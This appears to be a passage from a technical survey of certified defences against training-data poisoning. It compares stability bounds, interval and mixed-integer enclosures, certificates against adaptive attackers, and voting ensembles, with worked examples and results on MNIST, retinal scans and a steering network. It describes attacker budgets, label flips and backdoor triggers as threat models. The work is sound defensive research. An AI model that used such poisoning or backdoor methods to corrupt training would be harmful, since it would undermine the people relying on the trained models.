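The average of n numbers shows where each approach loses precision. The loss is (w − z)²/2, with w and every sample z between −1 and 1, and training uses full-batch gradient descent with step size α. The attacker replaces k of the n numbers, which shifts each of them by at most 2. If the drift before a step is r, the drift after it is at most

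(1 − α)r + 2αk/n

The drift starts at 0 and approaches 2k/n, and for SGD the expected drift has the same limits. The bound for strongly convex losses, 2Lk/(γn), is 4k/n here because L = 2 and γ = 1. This bound is twice as large as necessary because it uses L instead of the actual difference between the original and planted gradients.

Interval arithmetic makes a different mistake. The update is w − α(w − z), which contains w twice. Interval arithmetic calculates a range for the gradient w − z and then subtracts α times that range from the range of w, as if the two were unrelated. To find the upper end of the new interval, it combines the largest possible w in the first place with the smallest possible w in the second. As a result, the limit on the drift becomes

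(1 + α)r + 2αk/n

Each step now multiplies the previous limit by 1 + α instead of shrinking it. This is the growth factor 1 + αβ from the nonconvex theorem, since β = 1 for this loss. The loss is convex, but the calculation treats it as if it curved downward.

After T steps, interval arithmetic gives a bound of (2k/n)((1 + α)^T − 1). The table shows the results for n = 1,000, k = 10 and α = 0.01.

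| Steps | Largest possible drift | Stability bound | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 2.9 |

Interval arithmetic gives a tighter bound than uniform stability for the first 70 steps. After 500 steps its bound is at least 2, which is vacuous because two numbers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. Both bounds are valid, so a defender could use whichever is smaller at each step.

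The computed bound is also tighter when the clean numbers are close to zero. If they all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a replacement can shift a number by at most 1.1 instead of 2, which lowers every figure in the last column by 45%. The stability bound stays the same because it must also hold for datasets full of −1s.

Writing the update as (1 − α)w + αz, so that w appears only once, removes the problem, and interval arithmetic then gives the exact limit. A neural network's gradient depends on the parameters in too many places to be rewritten this way.

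Networks with many parameters add another source of error. The method picks the most damaging samples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The enclosure also includes the case where every parameter is at the end of its interval at once. If a million parameters can each move by 0.001, it includes parameter vectors at a distance of 1 from the clean model, even if no attack could move the model nearly that far.

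### Results on real data

Sosnin and colleagues tested the interval method on four tasks. The last column compares the time per training step with and without the enclosure.

| Task | Trained part | Samples | Batch size | Passes | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | Small fully connected networks | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.12 and 0.25 |
| Recognising MNIST digits | Linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 1.1 and 1.6 |
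| Detecting abnormal retinal scans | Dense layers of a small convolutional network | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 | 0.10 and 0.96 |
| Predicting steering angles | Dense layers of a self-driving network | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 | 42 and 53 |

The method takes at most about twice as much computation as ordinary training in three of the tasks and nearly ten times as much in the other, but the runs are very short. The MNIST run takes three gradient steps, because each pass is a single batch, and the electricity run takes about 200. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that informative guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes than usual. This is because the error in interval arithmetic grows exponentially with the number of steps, as the quadratic example shows.

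On the electricity data, the method gave informative bounds on the test error even when the attacker could make small changes to all 10,000 samples in a batch. The bounds became looser for wider or deeper networks and for larger step sizes.

For the retinal scans, the researchers trained the network without images of drusen, the rarest of the three abnormal classes, then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed drusen and might be poisoned. The certified accuracy is a lower limit on the accuracy after any allowed attack. It fell below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning once the attacker could change the pixels of about 500 images per batch by up to 0.02, or flip about 600 labels per batch. Beyond those limits, the certificate no longer guarantees that fine-tuning on poisoned data leaves the network at least as accurate as before.

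The guarantee failed against backdoors for another reason. The network was already easy to fool with small changes to its input, and limiting the poisoning doesn't fix that. Even with no poisoned training data, a trigger that changed each pixel by up to 0.009 brought the certified accuracy on triggered images below 50%.

The researchers trained the steering network's four convolutional layers beforehand on other videos, so only its dense layers were open to poisoning. They certified bounds on the network's squared error when an attacker slightly changes the recorded steering angles. In one example, the attacker could change up to 300 angles in each batch of 10,000 by up to 0.01. The bounds worsened quickly as the allowed change grew.

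None of these experiments certifies a large network trained from scratch. According to Sosnin and colleagues, interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth and are especially loose for the cross-entropy loss with many classes.

On MNIST, the interval method did worse than an older and simpler method, Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation (2020), which takes a vote over models trained on disjoint parts of the data. Hanneke and colleagues use a similar learner when a perfect rule exists. If 1,800 of 3,000 models vote for one digit and 900 for the runner-up, 449 flipped labels cannot change the result, because each can change only one vote. Sosnin and colleagues found no budget at which the interval method gave a stronger guarantee than voting. The interval method beat randomised smoothing, a method for linear models that averages predictions over random label noise, only when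 the attacker could flip few labels.

The voting results come from an ensemble of 3,000 models, each trained with only 20 of the 60,000 MNIST labels. Training the ensemble took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. The interval method also certifies ordinary training, whereas voting replaces the model the defender wanted to use with the ensemble.

### Exact enclosures and what they cost

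Interval arithmetic loses precision because it treats each occurrence of the same parameter as if it could vary independently. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by writing the whole training run as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 record which samples the attacker changes and which ReLU neurons are active. Each parameter at each step is a single variable wherever it appears. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values that each parameter can have at the end of training.

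The test used 128 points in two interlocking half-moon shapes. The model was a support vector machine with 10 parameters, trained for 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the combined width of the 10 final intervals.

| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
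| Exact program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact program, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact program, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The full program made the enclosure 22 times narrower than interval arithmetic did, but took about 1,500 times as long. Most of the gain came from treating the steps together. Solving each step exactly and passing only intervals to the next one still gave a combined width of 198.5, because the intervals discard the relationships between parameters.

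There were only 128 possible flips, so the researchers could also train a model for each one and compare its parameters with the computed intervals. For every parameter, some flip reached the lower limit and another reached the upper limit, so no narrower intervals would be valid. The certificates for individual inputs were still slightly too conservative, because a flip that pushes one parameter to its limit doesn't push all the others to theirs.

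Trying every attack works only for tiny budgets, since there are about 2 × 10^14 ways to flip 10 of 128 labels. The exact program avoids listing them, but it is NP-hard to solve and includes a copy of all the parameters for every training step. It also can't represent the cross-entropy loss exactly. For the larger tasks, Sosnin and colleagues went back to interval arithmetic.

### Attackers who adapt during training

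Uniform stability compares two fixed datasets, so the bound applies to an attacker who chooses all the planted samples before training starts. A system that keeps learning from its users gives attackers more freedom, because they can watch how the model changes and adjust what they submit.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned sample with fixed probability p and otherwise a clean one from a known distribution. The attacker sees the full parameter history and may choose any sample from a permitted set. It aims to maximise the long-run average of some loss ℓ(w), such as the model's error on a target group.

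Their certificate uses an arbitrary function λ of the parameters. If w′ is the parameter vector after one update from w, the attacker's long-run average is at most the largest value of

E[λ(w′)] + ℓ(w) − λ(w)

over all parameters w and all permitted poisoned samples. The terms with λ measure its expected change in one step. If λ is bounded, its average change over a long run is zero, so adding it does not affect the attacker's average loss. A well-chosen λ lowers the maximum, because it falls, on average, from the parameter values where the loss is high.

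Estimating the mean of a stream of numbers illustrates the result. Suppose the clean numbers are −1 or 1 with equal probability, the step size is 0.01, p is 10%, and the attacker wants to maximise w², the squared error of the estimated mean. Without poisoning, the long-run average of w² is about 0.005. An attacker who always submits 1 raises it to 0.015. An attacker who sees w and submits 1 when it is positive and −1 when it is negative raises it to about 0.016. With λ(w) = 79w², we can prove that no attacker can exceed 0.019. Adapting to w gains the attacker little in this example, but the same certificate covers adaptive attackers too.

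Bose and colleagues derive computable certificates for mean estimation and linear classifiers, with regularisation or added noise as the defence. Because the learner rarely knows the clean distribution in advance, they propose tuning the defence on simulated distributions to minimise a weighted sum of the loss without an attack and the certified loss with one.

The definition of uniform stability excludes adaptive attackers, but the convex drift limit of 2αL per planted step holds even against attackers who choose each sample just before it is used. The argument requires both runs to receive the same clean samples, so it fails if honest users respond to the poisoned model by submitting different data.

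Interval enclosures also cover adaptive attackers, because the calculation at each step accounts for the worst samples an attacker could choose for any parameters in the enclosure. Bose and colleagues, however, group the method with work on static and backdoor attacks. The method requires the clean data for each step, and on an endless stream the intervals would usually keep widening until they were useless.

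### Choosing between the approaches

A defender can compute a stability bound before collecting any data and use it to help choose the step size or regularisation strength. Interval and mixed-integer certificates require the data, and the defender must recompute them after every retraining. The table also includes the 2017 certificates of Steinhardt, Koh and Liang for defenders who discard outliers before training.

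| Approach | Main assumptions | Depends on the data | Computing cost | Guarantee | Largest models handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability bound, convex loss | Lipschitz and smooth loss, limited step size | No | Negligible | Limit on drift, for every seed with shuffling and constant steps | Linear models of any size |
| Stability bound, nonconvex loss | Lipschitz, smooth and bounded loss, steps of at most c/t | No | Negligible | Limit on the average change in loss | Any size, but only for runs that stay near their starting point |
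| Interval enclosure | Same start and order, clipping if replacements are arbitrary | Yes | 1.3 to 10 times ordinary training in the four tests | Limits on predictions and errors for one training run | Dense layers of a steering network |
| Mixed-integer enclosure | Same start and order, squared or hinge loss | Yes | Nearly an hour for 14 steps | As for intervals, but much tighter | 10 parameters |
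| Certificate for adaptive attackers | Known clean distribution, fixed chance of poisoning at each step | On the distribution only | Solving an optimisation problem | Limit on the attacker's long-run average gain | Linear classifiers |
| Outlier removal before training | Convex loss, large dataset, clean outliers that matter little | Yes | A search for the most damaging points to add | Approximate limit on the poisoned model's loss | Linear classifiers |
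| Voting over disjoint data | Enough data to train many separate models | Yes, through the votes | One training run per part, or 3,000 for MNIST | Unchanged label for each input with a clear majority | Any size, if each part of the data is large enough |
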